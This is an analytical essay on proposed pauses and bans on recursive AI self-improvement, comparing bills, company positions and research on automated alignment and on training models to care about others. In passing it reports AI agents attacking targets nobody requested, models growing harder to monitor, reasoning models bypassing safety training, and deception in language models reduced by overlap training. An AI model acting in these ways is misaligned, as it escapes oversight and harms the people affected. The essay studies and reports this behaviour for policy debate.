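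Khanna doesn't appear to have introduced the bill since. He has also proposed a treaty between the United States and China, arguing that a closed society has even more to fear from AI it can't control. In September he wanted the treaty to ban self-improving AI. IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reports that by 4 December he was calling for "a global pause on RSI", along with a pause on AI that exceeds human capabilities, compulsory kill switches, audits and verification. He conceded that a comprehensive treaty would not come soon with Donald Trump as president.

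Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did introduce a bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) sets out its two main measures:

- A pause would apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy one that was still unreleased, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had all its staff and had written the safety rules.
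- A permanent ban would apply to superintelligence, which the bill defines to include AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also restrict systems that could help to create it.

As The Standard describes it, this bill would stop self-improvement by pausing almost all work on new frontier models, whether people or AI systems do the work. Khanna, by contrast, said that the bill would specifically target self-improving AI. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and MeriTalk reports that a court could dissolve a company that broke it. The department could also order a company to disable a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

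Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban research as well. In *Why a research ban?*, a page on the book's website, they call research into more powerful and efficient AI algorithms "a lethal poison for humanity". They give the example of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, which made it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial chips. Another discovery like it, they argue, might let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware. Any law against superintelligence would then have to be much more intrusive, and would fail sooner. They also say that nobody knows how many discoveries remain before AI systems can do AI research well enough to build smarter ones, and that it could be one or five.

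Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. But they estimate that a law against publishing new ones would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations, and they would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. *If Anyone Builds It* offers no evidence for that figure. Still, they have found a gap in the narrower proposals. If the law only stops AI systems from doing the research, people can still discover the algorithm that makes self-improvement cheap and easy to hide. To close that gap, they would criminalize work that university researchers now publish openly, including work that makes AI cheaper for hospitals.

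| Proposal | Act forbidden | Parties bound | Duration | Condition for lifting | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, according to BOL News | AI systems independently developing more capable successors beyond meaningful human oversight | AI companies | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; he favours treaties and international institutions |
| AI Safety Connect and other groups | RSI beyond a common threshold, which governments have yet to set | Frontier developers | Temporary | RSI "can be done safely" | An independent authority, with independent auditors |
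| Brakel, for the Future of Life Institute | Use of RSI beyond an unspecified limit | AI companies | Temporary, starting immediately | Researchers have made RSI safe | Governments, by putting pressure on companies |
| Khanna's planned bill, as Stan describes it | Models that recursively self-improve, or that change their own objectives or controls | Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI | Temporary | Federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity | A new federal agency, with auditors inside each developer |
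| Sanders and Casar's bill, as The Standard describes it | Training or modifying the largest models; creating superintelligence | Companies and individuals in the United States | Temporary for the pause, permanent for superintelligence | For the pause, a fully staffed department with safety rules in place | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, in If Anyone Builds It | Research into better AI algorithms, and publishing it | Everyone, including academics | Not specified | Not specified | Police and intelligence agencies, national and international |

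The conditions for lifting a suspension matter almost as much as the acts it forbids. Brakel's condition is scientific, but he doesn't say what evidence would meet it or who would judge it. A suspension on those terms could last indefinitely if researchers kept disagreeing, or end early if a government accepted a company's assurances. Sanders and Casar's condition is much easier to check, because anyone can see whether a department has its staff and rules. But a government could meet it without learning anything new about how to control AI. Khanna combines the two approaches, since his agency would have to approve the activity even after the safeguards existed. His condition is the most workable of these, although its effect would depend on what the agency asked developers to prove.

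Amodei has suggested a much weaker suspension. His outline for legislation, published on 30 November, includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors, Common Dreams reports. That is longer than the 14 days Anthropic has set for itself. The wait would end on a fixed date, and the company would need to meet separate safety thresholds before going further. Casar replied that Congress must ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. It is harder than these wordings suggest to say where each would draw the line and whether anyone could enforce it.

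### The governments' joint call

Campaigners had been asking governments for an international agreement since at least September 2025, when they launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. They warned that people would find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control of AI, and asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do.

A year later, more than 27 heads of state and government signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". AI Safety Connect describes it as a call for AI to remain under human control, and Brakel says the leaders want an international institution to govern the technology. He welcomed it as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies can't manage the risks alone.

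The call probably doesn't limit self-improvement. Both groups of campaigners praise it and then ask for such a limit as a further step, and neither says the leaders took a position on the subject. The campaigners would surely have mentioned one, since a limit was their main demand. The leaders' support for human control is compatible with a ban on fully autonomous RSI, but a government could sign the call and still let its companies automate as much of their research as they liked.

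### Prospects in Congress

Republican leaders opposed binding rules throughout the autumn. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September against smothering American innovation and losing the race to China. According to Common Dreams, he later said he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary, and Trump said the technology companies would police each other. One of Trump's executive orders rules out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing new models, which conflicts with Khanna's plan for a licensing agency.

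Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at a minimum of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Sanders and Casar's bill was still in committee late in the year, and Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets.

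These majorities are large enough to pass a bill in the House but not to make it law against Trump's wishes. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, they would need four Republican votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. The Associated Press expects some help from Republicans who are sceptical of the industry, but legislators who would vote to regulate AI may not vote to ban self-improvement.

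## The case for continuing, with conditions or without a ban

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked Congress to regulate them, but neither wants Congress to stop developers from using AI in AI research. Both would continue using AI this way and hold back only from fully autonomous recursive self-improvement (RSI). They also want to use AI to help make AI safe. A few newer companies openly pursue self-improving AI, and some critics think limits on it would be unworkable or would mainly protect the leading companies.

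### OpenAI: automate research, but keep people in charge

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that fully autonomous RSI isn't happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI does aim to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision.

The company gave its reasons twelve days later in a proposal for international standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper, strengthen alignment research and improve the defence of critical infrastructure. OpenAI also sees a danger that people could lose practical control of AI development because they can't oversee research they no longer understand.

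On this view, the danger comes from people losing track of the work AI does, so a developer that keeps people in charge can let AI do the work and have most of the benefits now while avoiding most of the danger. But people have to be able to keep supervising effectively as AI does more. The proposal, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, lists "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among the company's goals, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't yet have a reliable way to do this. OpenAI also says that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). So unless monitoring improves too, the supervision that would make automated research acceptable will weaken as the research succeeds.

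Lehane says that if OpenAI can't meet a safety standard without slowing down, the standard should come first. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* adds the condition that any decision to go ahead must depend on "informed democratic choices" about the benefits and risks. The proposal asks for shared measures of progress towards RSI, and for rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. AI safety institutes in countries such as India, Japan and the United Kingdom would help develop these standards, and each government would decide whether to write them into law.

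However, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the standards would not by themselves create licences, compulsory reviews before release or a duty to get approval. They would give no outside body the power to tell OpenAI that fully autonomous RSI is still unsafe. Lehane does want compulsory national rules with independent assessment, and he wants governments to decide when development should slow or stop, but he doesn't say what evidence should lead them to that decision.

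OpenAI's leaders again argued for continuing AI development on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

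During the year, OpenAI narrowed what it meant by RSI, while Anthropic broadened its use of the term. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) described RSI as AI speeding up AI development and reported "early signs" of it in current systems. In September, Lehane wrote that agents doing research tasks that take skilled people several days were *not* RSI, although they would be under the June description. Anthropic's June essay kept the term for full autonomy, but by September Amodei was writing that RSI was starting to happen across the industry. Despite these changes in definition, both companies say they will hold back from the fully autonomous kind.

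### Anthropic: slow down without stopping

In June, Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic offered treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Three months later, Amodei (2026) asked for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

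Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was that the swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that companies must pursue RSI "very carefully, if at all". In November he called fully autonomous RSI "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

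Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about alignment was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other ways he would use the time, including more testing and interpretability work, which studies what happens inside a model.

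This is a good reason to value time more now than in 2023, but it doesn't favour a slowdown over a pause, because researchers could study today's models just as well if nobody were training new ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three other reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely.

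The first reason for continuing is mostly about China. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he wants to protect that lead while companies slow down, through export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on China's remote access to data centres, and better protection against theft of models. But the risk of losing the lead is a reason to oppose only a pause that China doesn't join. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone. If he wouldn't, China isn't the deciding reason.

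Amodei has a personal reason to care about AI's benefits. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and far more patients could die waiting for those cures during a long pause than during a short slowdown.

The third reason matters most, but Amodei does least to support it. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed, and says that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz rightly objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Choices clearly change the risk, but that doesn't show how far they can reduce it, especially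 for systems that nobody has built yet. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why the company would find that out, or why it would then stop.

Amodei also has to explain why a company worried about speed should be one of the leaders. His answer is the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits choose the company partly for that reason, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but thinks Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate. If he is right, rivals would be copying inadequate practices while racing to match Anthropic's models.

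Amodei's main proposal for RSI is to slow it by law, through the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the wait would apply to a much more capable model, a qualified agency could extend it, and the company could still use the model for safety work. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The comparison is apt because the rule would have the most effect if the loop became very fast. Suppose each new model is capable enough to trigger the rule and its developer needs it to build the next one. A 90-day wait would then allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six, even if training took no time. The 14-day wait Anthropic has set for itself would allow 26. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes that wait as experimental. If a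 new model takes many months to build anyway, any of these waits would have much less effect, since staff could keep working with the older model in the meantime. The rule therefore limits the worst case without slowing development much otherwise, provided that people learn enough during the wait to notice a dangerous model.

### Using AI to solve alignment

AI can also speed up the research meant to keep it safe. If developers use AI to make models more capable while people do alignment research without it, alignment will fall further behind. A developer could instead use each generation of AI to help align the next. OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. Lehane says the aim is to make the next generation safer and easier to control, "not simply more capable". Amodei's exemption for safety work has a similar purpose, since it would let a new model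 start on alignment research at once.

This argument counts against some bans more than others. Sanders and Casar's bill would stop anyone from modifying the largest models during its pause, and many alignment experiments require such changes. Bengio's proposal would let alignment work continue, because people could still use AI in research they direct. So anyone who thinks AI is essential to alignment can still support a ban on fully autonomous RSI.

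However, an exemption for safety work would be hard to apply. A method for training models to follow instructions more reliably may make them safer, but it also makes them better research assistants.

An Anthropic experiment gives this approach some support. Claude agents did far better than two researchers when studying how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. But the agents had a score to improve, and nobody has a score for the hardest question in alignment, which is whether a system will behave well once it is more capable than the people checking it. Agents could do very well on every existing test without answering that question.

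Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher and game theorist, makes a more basic objection in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). He thinks getting some help from AI is a good idea, but says that *fully* automating alignment research seems "a contradiction in terms". If people hand over all of the remaining work, building the automated researcher is the last alignment work they do themselves, and nobody outside the process will correct that system later if it is misaligned. People would have to do this last piece well, and he doubts that they can without a clear idea of which outcomes to prepare for.

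He allows one possible exception. If the system could simulate people faithfully, it could in effect keep asking them what they want. Nobody can do this today. A less faithful simulation would depend on what the AI had learned about people, which is one of the things alignment is supposed to get right.

A supporter could reply that people will stay involved and correct the automated researcher as it works, as OpenAI says it intends. Conitzer thinks this may be hard if RSI takes off, because the process could move too fast or require judgements too complex for people. He also points out that leading models have recently failed in ways he isn't sure anybody clearly anticipated. For example, after further training on harmless reasoning tasks, reasoning models can use their reasoning to bypass their safety training. If a similar failure appeared in an automated research process, that process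 would have to detect a kind of fault its designers had not thought of.

Conitzer would rather have automated alignment research than nothing if somebody starts RSI anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". He cites *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues. His impression is that the people most enthusiastic about automating alignment don't feel at all ready for RSI today. They want more AI in alignment research, but most of them presumably wouldn't see that as a reason to let the whole process run without people.

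### Companies that want self-improving AI

The start-up Recursive has made RSI its whole purpose. On its website, which Conitzer quotes, the company says it is "pioneering safe, self-improving superintelligence that expands the boundaries of human possibility". In October, a WIRED headline called its latest model "scary good". Conitzer also names Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop as companies in the same field.

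An AI that could keep improving its own ability to do research might find treatments and technologies far sooner than people would, and a company that thought the risk was small would have little reason to wait. Conitzer models two developers deciding whether to start RSI. If each project is expected to do damage to both sides worth a quarter of its owner's gain, both developers are better off when both go ahead than when neither does. So it can be reasonable to welcome self-improvement if the risk is low enough. Recursive's website uses the word "safe", but Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risk well enough to quantify it, and he says that as long as that's true, nobody can assert that RSI is safe.

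Some people argue for going ahead even when they think the risk is high, because somebody else will do it anyway. Whether this argument works depends on how much danger each additional project adds. If one developer's project would already put everyone at risk and a second would add no danger, the second developer may as well take the benefits. But joining in makes things worse if every project adds a danger of its own. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between these extremes. Even where joining in makes sense, both developers could be better off if neither had started.

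The large developers may be closer to Recursive than their statements suggest. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September, wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His remark is a judgement about where they are heading and doesn't show that either plans to remove people from the process. Google has said less about limits. Logan Kilpatrick, who works there, said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker, which also counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

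### Critics of a slowdown

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, rejected Anthropic's June proposal. He told Scientific American that he didn't think it was genuine, that he saw no real cause for concern, and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were joining a "hype train".

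"Zero chance" now looks too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both since delayed some training. But Giansiracusa may have been right about Musk, who runs the AI company xAI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, then added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping a model from the public does not prevent self-improvement, because the developer can still use it to build the next one.

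Giansiracusa's doubt about Anthropic's motives is harder to settle. The company had just filed confidentially to go public, and a claim that its models might soon build their own successors could impress investors, though it could also be true. Conitzer finds it odd for a company to advertise a product by describing the damage it can do, and he thinks many of the employees who give such warnings are sincere.

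Other critics worry about who would gain from the rules. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan would let established developers write the rules and shut out newcomers. OpenAI and Anthropic would apply their proposed rules only to companies at the frontier, which Lehane says would spare start-ups and small developers. That would protect Argil as it is now, but a start-up that got close to the frontier would have to follow rules its rivals had shaped.

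Recursive is a difficult case for either side. If a law exempted it because it was small, it could pursue RSI freely until it reached the frontier, which might happen quickly if RSI worked well. If the law covered it from the start, the restrictions would burden Recursive most, because RSI is its only project. Lehane argues that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier developers now largely set their own. This is a fair reply to someone who wants no rules, but it does not address the complaint that the same companies would have too much influence over the new rules.

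Le Pogam also objects that Amodei says a lot about making AI trustworthy but nothing about ensuring that the regulators who could shut it down are trustworthy. An agency that could extend a waiting period for one company and end it for another would have a great deal of power over both. Congress could limit that power with deadlines and a right of appeal, a smaller change than giving up the idea of an agency. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, although Altman had publicly agreed with the September essay.

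### When it would be safe to go ahead

OpenAI has promised to wait until fully autonomous RSI is safe, but there is no agreed way to tell when that is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that RSI is a serious security risk, but no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The institute also expects RSI to arrive through many small improvements, so there may be no single event to react to.

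In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where the organisers put him in a working group on when it would make sense to proceed with RSI. The group's leader wanted a list of specific, achievable conditions. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others were sceptical too, but over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet with conditions.

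Their conditions had little in common. Some were fairly concrete, such as first fixing weaknesses in computer security, while others were much more abstract, such as a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity and the world. Another was to ensure that the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe by sending out space probes, which Conitzer doesn't think was a joke. The group couldn't agree on what would make RSI acceptable, even though its members shared a general worry about it. A group of AI company managers might have written a shorter list.

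They first had to clarify what they meant by RSI, since AI might do all the work while people only supply more hardware or approve each step. Conitzer fears that people would then approve steps they didn't understand because the AI argued that they were safe. He compares them to a judge who must decide on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI's judgment about a still more capable one. OpenAI's promise of human supervision could fail in this way even if a person approved every change.

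Conitzer traces the deeper disagreement to what people expected to happen. RSI might fizzle out and leave somewhat better AI of the familiar kind. If it really took off, members of the group seem to have imagined three different levels of outcome:

- At the first level, AI is a much stronger version of what exists now. It hacks systems and proves theorems with far more ease, but it affects the physical world only through the kinds of connections that already exist.
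- At the second level, AI acts in the physical world directly. It might run factories full of robots, build new factories or send out space probes, but it still reasons in ways that people can understand.
- At the third level, AI understands the world in a fundamentally different way, and people can no longer follow what it is doing or why.

He explains the third level with a dog whose owner is deciding whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants to eat first or go to the park, but it has no useful opinion about the move and won't understand it even afterwards. Similarly, an AI might sincerely want to know what people think of its plans, but their answers would be useless to it.

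Each level needs different conditions. Better computer security would help a lot at the first level, especially if it covered the automated laboratories that people are now building. At the second, people would also want control over robots and factories. Neither would be enough at the third, where people couldn't judge whether the AI was staying within the limits they had set.

These pictures may also explain some of the disagreement about policy. Anthropic predicted in its June essay that ordinary bottlenecks would set the pace of change in most people's lives, because "more intelligence can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". Conitzer places this forecast below the third level and perhaps below the second. If the forecast is right, a waiting period makes sense, because people could spend 60 or 90 days studying a model they are able to understand. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a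 story with hints of the third level, in which an AI's thoughts drift into something like a foreign language, so the safeguards that look for bad thoughts miss them. If they are right, a longer wait wouldn't help much.

Conitzer isn't sure that anyone has thought carefully about which level is likely. His condition is that people first find a coherent way to think about these questions. That is sensible, but it would be hard to write into law because nobody could easily show that they had met it. If the third level is possible, people couldn't rely on checking the AI's work afterwards, so they would have to get its aims right before the process began. Sutskever's proposal is about those aims.

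## Whether care for sentient life can be built, and whether it would protect people

Sutskever's aim would help only if somebody could build an AI that cares about sentient life, and if people would live well alongside it. He also claimed that such an AI would be easier to build than one that cares about people alone. Each of these three claims could be true while the others are false.

He hoped care for sentient life could be built because of his claim about shared circuits in the human brain, and he mentioned mirror neurons in support in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. If he is right, a sentient AI might come to care about other beings without anyone having to define care.

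### Mirror neurons and empathy

A mirror neuron fires both when an animal does something and when it watches another animal do the same. Neuroscientists first found these cells in macaques. Their existence in people stayed controversial until researchers recorded mirror activity directly in the brains of surgical patients, according to *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review of research on infants. So Sutskever is right that brains use some of the same machinery for oneself and for others.

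The connection with empathy is much less certain. *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy* takes the favourable view that the mirror system may help to process the sight of another's pain. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* describes a brain-imaging study in which people with stronger mirror activity also scored higher on an empathy questionnaire. Differences in mirror activity accounted for about 40% of the variation in their scores. That is a strong relationship by the standards of psychology, but it doesn't show that mirror activity causes empathy.

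Other findings are less favourable. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* cites an analysis that concluded that mirroring someone's movements is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing their intentions. An early theory blamed autism on faulty mirror neurons, but it met heavy criticism and failed replications, according to *Religiosity of adults on the autism spectrum*. Gregory Hickok, one of the main critics, questions how far the research on monkeys applies to people. *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons*, a survey of the field from 1996 to 2024, credits critics like him with making researchers more cautious. *Replika in the Metaverse* calls the evidence for mirror-neuron accounts of empathy inconclusive.

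### Why modelling others might not lead to caring about them

Sutskever's argument could hold without mirror neurons, because other kinds of shared circuit might have the same effect. Millidge (2023) makes the best case for this in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. The brain can't experience every possible situation, so it learns to predict rewards from its internal picture of the world. In that picture, "I am being hugged" and "she is being hugged" are close together because both involve a hug. A brain that has learned to value being hugged may therefore also value her being hugged, even if its underlying drives are entirely selfish.

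Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that learning would soon correct this mistake. Someone who likes tofu might expect to like feta because the two look alike, but would stop expecting that after tasting feta and finding it horrible. Similarly, a friend eating lunch doesn't make you any less hungry, and your brain has plenty of chances to learn this.

Suppose an AI assigns a value of 10 to getting a cookie itself and, through overlap, a value of 2 to a friend's getting one. The friend's cookie brings the AI no reward. If each cookie the friend gets removes a tenth of the remaining gap between the assigned value and the reward, the value falls from 2 to about 0.7 after 10 cookies and about 0.24 after 20. The AI still understands that its friend enjoys cookies, but it has nearly stopped caring whether the friend gets one.

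One answer is that people often care about others for a lifetime, so this correction clearly doesn't finish in them. Byrnes agrees that such care often lasts, and sees this as a sign that evolution added a specific mechanism to maintain it. Shared representations might be part of that mechanism. But an AI would then need the mechanism too, and its developer would have to work out what it is.

Sutskever raised a similar puzzle a few minutes after making his claim about empathy. He said evolution had given people a very reliable desire for good standing in society, but he didn't know how. A desire for food that smells good is easy to explain because smell is a chemical signal, whereas the brain has to work out social standing from many pieces of information. He suggested that evolution might have pointed the desire at a fixed location in the brain, then rejected the idea because people who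 lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the other half.

Wanting to be liked is different from caring about others, so Sutskever didn't contradict himself. But if care for others also depends on something evolution built in, he has no explanation of how to build it into an AI.

### What people's treatment of animals suggests

People have the shared circuits, they are sentient, and many of them love animals. Yet they kill tens of billions of farmed land animals a year, often after keeping them in conditions that most dog owners would never accept for their dogs. Sutskever conceded of human empathy for animals that "you might argue it's not big enough". This is a serious problem for his argument because people are his only example, and they usually put fairly small benefits, such as the taste of meat, ahead of their empathy for other species.

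People also tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them. If an AI cared in the same way, it would care more about other AIs than about people. People might then be treated as animals are now, with a few adored as pets and the rest largely ignored.

Some people extend their care widely, and societies have come to care about groups they once ignored. A developer could try to train an AI to care more widely than most people do. But the training would then have to produce most of that care, and shared circuits would at best provide a starting point.

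This also weakens the claim that it is easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares about people alone. Sutskever's comparison leaves out an AI that cares mainly about AIs, which is what one would expect from human behaviour. He has a point that a sentient AI might find "people only" an arbitrary limit, since it would exclude the AI itself. A developer would have to maintain that limit against the AI's own reasoning.

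But a wider aim would probably be harder to achieve in practice. A camera can recognise a person, but nobody can reliably tell whether a crab or a language model is sentient. Developers can also train an AI using complaints from people it has treated badly, which they can't get from fish.

### Training a model to treat itself and others alike

Researchers at AE Studio have tried to build something like Sutskever's shared circuit. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained language models to process text about themselves and text about others more similarly. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they concerned. For example, in one prompt the model wants to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself, and in the other Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to him. The researchers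 ran both prompts through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer. They adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference between the two sets of activations at one layer.

In the main test scenario, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar. Both want an expensive object, but only the model knows which room it is in, and Bob asks where to look. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if it sent Bob to the room with a cheap object. They trained each model five times and tested every version on 250 examples. They also tried a "treasure hunt", a different story in which the model could mislead Bob.

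| Model | Deceptive answers before training | After training | Treasure hunt, before | Treasure hunt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 9.4% | 100% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% | 99.6% | 0% |

These effects are large, while asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The training carried over to the treasure hunt in the two larger models but not at all in the smallest. The larger models lost a little general ability. A workshop version of the paper reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the starting rate seems to depend a good deal on the details of the test.

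Greater overlap may not have caused all of the improvement. In Gemma, deception fell by about 90 percentage points, but the researchers' usual measure of overlap across layers didn't change. They then measured a different set of layers and found an increase.

The bigger problem is that the models could have learned to be honest with Bob without caring about him. The training pushed them to answer for Bob as they would answer for themselves. A model trying to get the expensive object would choose the right room for itself, so after training it sends Bob there too. An AI that cared about the victims of burglary might even have good reason to lie to him. Carauleanu and colleagues present the method as a way to make AI more honest, and their results are evidence about honesty in simple stories, which is different from care for sentient life.

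They also ran a simulation that bears on Byrnes's objection. One agent knew where a goal was, a second agent followed the first, and the first was rewarded for luring the second into a trap. When the researchers added overlap training, the first agent behaved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive, even though it was still rewarded for deception. So rewarding selfish behavior doesn't always produce it. But the overlap training continued alongside the reward, and Byrnes's argument suggests the overlap would fade once developers stopped training for it. The researchers want to test the method on models that conceal their intentions over long periods.

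Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, criticise overlap training as "primarily intuition-driven" and point out that it works only if researchers can correctly find where a model represents itself and others. They propose instead an AI that recognises another agent by testing whether imagining something like itself at work lets it predict what happens. In a small grid world, their system watched one agent heading for an edge and a decoy moving at random. It learned to imitate the real agent and performed almost as well as that agent did, although its own starting point came from a different game. This is a promising way to find out what another being wants, but Kuhn and colleagues haven't yet built the part that would make the system act on what it learns, and the same knowledge could be used to deceive people.

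Other experiments suggest that AI models learn to represent empathy more easily than they learn to act on it. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), simple networks playing a game designed to encourage cooperation developed shared representations of self and other when they were the right size and the game linked the players. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), simple classifiers that read the activations of three language models could separate empathic from unempathic text almost perfectly, even in the one model without safety training. If that model represents empathy as well as the others do, we can infer little from the representation about how a model will behave.

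Rewarding empathy directly can also have bad side effects. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes a trial in which a 7-billion-parameter model became more empathic but less honest about its beliefs and worse at recalling facts. The trial was a single training run, so the result may not hold for other models. But it shows how a developer could improve a measure of empathy and end up with an AI that serves people worse.

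### If AI systems aren't sentient

Sutskever said that "the AI itself will be sentient" and gave no reason. There is no agreed test for sentience in a machine. A chatbot's descriptions of its feelings are weak evidence, because it learned from the writing of people who were describing theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a superintelligence won't necessarily be sentient. Ruling sentience out would be just as rash as assuming it, because nobody knows what makes a brain sentient.

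Part of Sutskever's argument would still hold if AIs felt nothing. A network can use the same circuit for itself and others whether or not it has experiences, and none of the overlap experiments assumed that it did. But such an AI would have no pain of its own to use as a model for anyone else's, so it would have to learn about suffering from what people have written. Because it would have goals and plans, its care might extend to whatever else has them, and it could end up caring about a corporation while overlooking a newborn baby. It would also have no personal reason to object to a "people only" limit, so Sutskever's reason for thinking his aim would be easier to achieve would no longer apply.

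AI sentience therefore helps his case, because sentient AIs may find it easier to care about sentient life. It also hurts his case, because the AIs would be part of the sentient life they care about.

### A small minority

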